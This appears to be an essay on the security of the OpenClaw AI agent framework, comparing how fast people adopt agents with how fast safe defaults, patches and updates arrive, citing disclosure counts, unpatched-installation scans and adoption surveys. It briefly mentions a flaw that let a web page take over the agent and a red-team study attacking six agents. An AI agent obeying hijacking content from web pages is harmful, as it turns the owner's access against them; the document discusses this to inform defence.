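Someone can install OpenClaw and connect it to a mailbox in one evening. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort describes people giving it their email, calendars and social media accounts, and developers giving it command-line access and the keys to their companies' systems. A person can therefore go from first trial to the riskiest kind of use the same evening.

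Faults also do more damage in an agent. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes two common weaknesses in newly installed agents: management ports left open and programs running with more permissions than they need. An attacker who exploits these in an ordinary application gets that application's data, but in an agent the attacker may get everything the owner can reach.

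One flaw can also affect every copy of an agent at once. According to the University of Toronto, every version before the late January 2026 release had the flaw that let a web page take over the agent. By contrast, a website without encryption endangered only its own visitors.

People disagree about how badly an ordinary OpenClaw installation behaves under attack. In the February 2026 paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the researchers had disabled guardrails, allowed broad command-line access and left the sandbox off. He is right that the experiment doesn't show what a typical user gets. But two of the three conditions are close to the ordinary settings, since OpenClaw ran commands without approval and left the sandbox for owners to turn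 on.

### Why time may be longer

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, a person or firm deciding to use a product, and use spreading more widely through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models does not change how people work equally suddenly.

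Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for almost forty years, until owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need similar changes before benefiting much from AI.

They also argue that new AI methods reach the riskiest uses last. In earlier work they listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A warning tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution is needed. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it relied on whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Organisations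 that have seen such failures give a new system minor tasks first and extend its powers as it proves reliable.

If people start risky uses D years after they adopt a product, the share exposed to serious harm when the safety practice arrives is F(L − D) instead of F(L). With Android's rates, a five-year lag and a two-year wait before risky use, that share is 28% instead of 73%. A two-year wait would give the makers of open frameworks most of the time they need.

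Surveys that count everyone who has tried AI can hide such a wait. The essay cites the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, and adds that this use made up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. A later guide in the two men's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The guide also criticises a popular chart of how fast apps reached 100 million users. ChatGPT got there in two months, but apparently needed another year to reach 200 million.

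### Replies from adoption data

Newer data suggest that more people are using generative AI and that they are using it more. The share of people using it rose from 40% in 2024 to 62% by mid-2026, and 45% of employed adults used it for their jobs. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it. Epoch AI estimates that the text OpenAI's models processed per user may have grown up to twentyfold between late 2023 and late 2024, although longer answers could explain part of that. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology points out that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of almost any other companies.

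Other figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT's paying users rose from 6 million to 20 million between January 2024 and April 2025, but its total users rose faster, so the paying share fell from about 5.5% to 4%. Companies still seem cautious, since only a fifth of those in Genpact's survey used agents broadly.

Slow growth so far is weak evidence about how fast adoption will be later. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The table supports the point about a gradual start, because a curve that reaches 33% after five years and one that reaches 73% look the same after one year.

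People had been slow to switch to thinking models themselves, but according to the same guide, use rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. Claude Code likewise began approving its own actions by default on several plans in August 2026. A maker can thus shorten D for millions of people in a day by changing a default.

For open frameworks, the main disagreement is whether D is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting a wait mostly concern organisations, which have to consider managers, regulators and legal liability. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home needs nobody's permission. Their argument therefore seems sound for a bank considering agents but weak for the individuals who have driven OpenClaw's spread. Programmers fall in between, because they adopted agents very quickly and their work affects everyone who uses their software.

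Narayanan and Kapoor write that safety regulation could fail if adoption were too fast for regulators to step in. They say they had seen no such case in consequential tasks, and that the adoption rate of new applications is a key figure to watch. In their guide, they add that early internet users learned gradually, at work or at a friend's house, while they waited for prices to fall. Users of AI products get new abilities immediately, without this period of practice.

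In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that someone who wants to cause harm can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They base their optimism about misuse on society's ability to defend itself, not on slow diffusion.

### Faster discovery and faster fixes

OpenClaw's popularity attracted both attackers and researchers looking for faults. Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 470 advisories. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and another 150 followed in twelve days while the maintainers were still merging earlier fixes. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 published advisories by May 15.

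Attention also brings many invalid reports. Steinberger reports that the project received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Some treated an agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although agents are built to do that. A widely used data-transfer program, curl, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January 2026 after a flood of similar submissions. Steinberger says the number of incoming reports has dropped a lot since then. Genuine flaws kept turning up, but new advisories fell from about twelve a day in late February to four or five a day in the first half of May.

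AI can help with the repairs. Fort's company, AISLE, used its own AI system to find and help fix 15 flaws in OpenClaw within a couple of weeks, though this account comes from the company's own site and AISLE sells the service. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week of a programme with OpenAI, engineers using AI models found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects and submitted 64 changes. It also warns that such models produce so many findings that overworked maintainers struggle to tell real bugs from plausible mistakes.

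Faster repairs shorten the life of a single flaw, but they may do little to shorten L. A default like the sandbox depends on how much convenience users will be asked to give up, and AI can't settle that by writing code faster. The same AI tools help attackers find flaws, including those that maintainers have fixed but many owners have not yet patched.

### Installations that nobody updates

OpenClaw released the patch for the web-page flaw on January 29, five days before researchers disclosed it. Techzine reported that most installations found in a scan were still running older versions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on February 9 that 12,812 of 28,663 reachable addresses, or 45%, were open to takeover. It also puts the exploitable share at 63%, which must be calculated from a different total. By late March, more than 15,000 installations were still directly exploitable through known flaws,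 according to reports that *ASTELD* cites. Because the searches differ, we can't tell from these numbers whether the problem grew.

The best long-term evidence comes from Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet every day for a year and recorded the version of each copy that anyone could reach. For five security fixes, they followed the addresses running an older version until February 2026:

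- Only 0.43–2.90% had upgraded.
- Between 30% and 65% had disappeared or stopped reporting a version.
- The rest, roughly a third to two-thirds, were still running a version without the fix.

The overall share of outdated copies often fell anyway, because new installations had newer software. For one fix, it dropped from 61% to 41% in two months. Hardly any owners installed the patch, though the decline could be mistaken for that. Some new installations also ran outdated versions, and a 2024 release was the most common version over the whole year.

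According to Epoch AI, half of eligible iPhones moved from one yearly version of iOS to the next within about five weeks, and 70% within about five months.

OpenClaw probably lies somewhere between the two. Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to similar programs. People who leave a server open to the internet are also likely to be less careful than most, and a server counts as having disappeared when its owner replaces it with a new one. Many OpenClaw owners seem to update, judging by its weekly downloads, but updating takes some effort. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advises owners to make a backup before they upgrade, because the new version stores past conversations differently. The project has also put the fixes from its September audit into a long-term support version, according to ClawBeat, so cautious owners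 can get them without moving to 2.0.

If owners don't update, exposure continues after the default changes. At Android's rates, with a two-year lag, about 2.5 million people would have started before the practice arrived. If none of them ever updated or stopped using the program, they would add 2.5 million user-years of exposure every year, more than the 1.9 million accumulated before the change.

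### What each measure changes and costs

Safety measures can shorten L, slow F or protect people who adopted before the default.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | shorter L | the agent can do less until the owner grants access |
| Review of add-ons | shorter L | add-ons arrive later, and some harmless ones get blocked |
| Automatic updates | fewer unprotected users after L | an update may break a working installation |
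| Warnings from cloud companies | fewer unprotected users after L | the company checks its customers' servers |
| Staged release | slower or later F | people wait for something they could use now |
| Limits on access to AI models | slower F | higher prices or less choice |

Steinberger says that OpenClaw's safe defaults make it work less well on single computers to protect people who share an agent, although most users never face the threats these defaults guard against. A sandbox for everyone would help more people, but it would need extra software on each computer, making installation harder just after version 2.0 made it easier.

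Reviewing add-ons takes daily work. In one month the project closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose add-ons the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. These mistakes delay honest authors but affect users little, because suspicious add-ons remain available with a warning.

Automatic updates would be the most helpful measure for the people in Xu and colleagues' data. But anyone who stole the project's publishing account could use them to break into every installation at once, so they depend on protections like npm's staged publishing. For copies on rented servers, Xu and colleagues suggest that cloud companies warn customers whose software is open to the internet and change the settings of ready-made installations. Ten companies hosted 47% of the open Ollama copies, counted by the days each was online. The same approach could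 work for OpenClaw on servers, but not on home laptops.

A staged release delays adoption. If makers hold a product back by d years and keep working on its safety, the share of adopters who come before the default falls from F(L) to F(L − d), as if the practice had arrived d years sooner. With Android's rates and a three-year lag, either a half-year delay or a default that arrives half a year sooner lowers that share from 28% to 19% and total exposure from 5.8 to 3.4 million user-years. But with a delay, people lose 2.4 million user-years of use, while an earlier default lets them have those years with protection. Waiting may also postpone the discovery of flaws, since OpenClaw's came to light because so many people were looking. Maintainers of open frameworks could hold back only new features, because anyone can already copy the existing code.

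Model providers have more power to slow adoption. When Anthropic stopped OpenClaw users from running the agent on their Claude subscriptions, its weekly downloads fell but later recovered. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limiting access to powerful models gains a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. Keeping the limits effective would then require licensing models and restricting research. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer investment in what they call resilience, such as better patching, payments for reported flaws and security testing for schools and hospitals. Access limits can also hinder protection. In the 1990s the American government restricted encryption software to keep it from criminals, but it later dropped the restrictions and encryption became the basis of online banking.

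Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who can lock in measures that don't work if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The F(L) table suggests that the right timing depends on the measure. Maintainers can reverse a default within days, so they risk little by adopting the sandbox or stricter approvals before the evidence is complete. Licences and access limits are much harder to undo, and governments have time to collect evidence during the first year, when only about 4% of eventual adopters have joined on either curve. By the end of the third year the share could be anywhere from 15% to 63%, so a government that starts counting regular users only then may be starting after most eventual adopters have joined.
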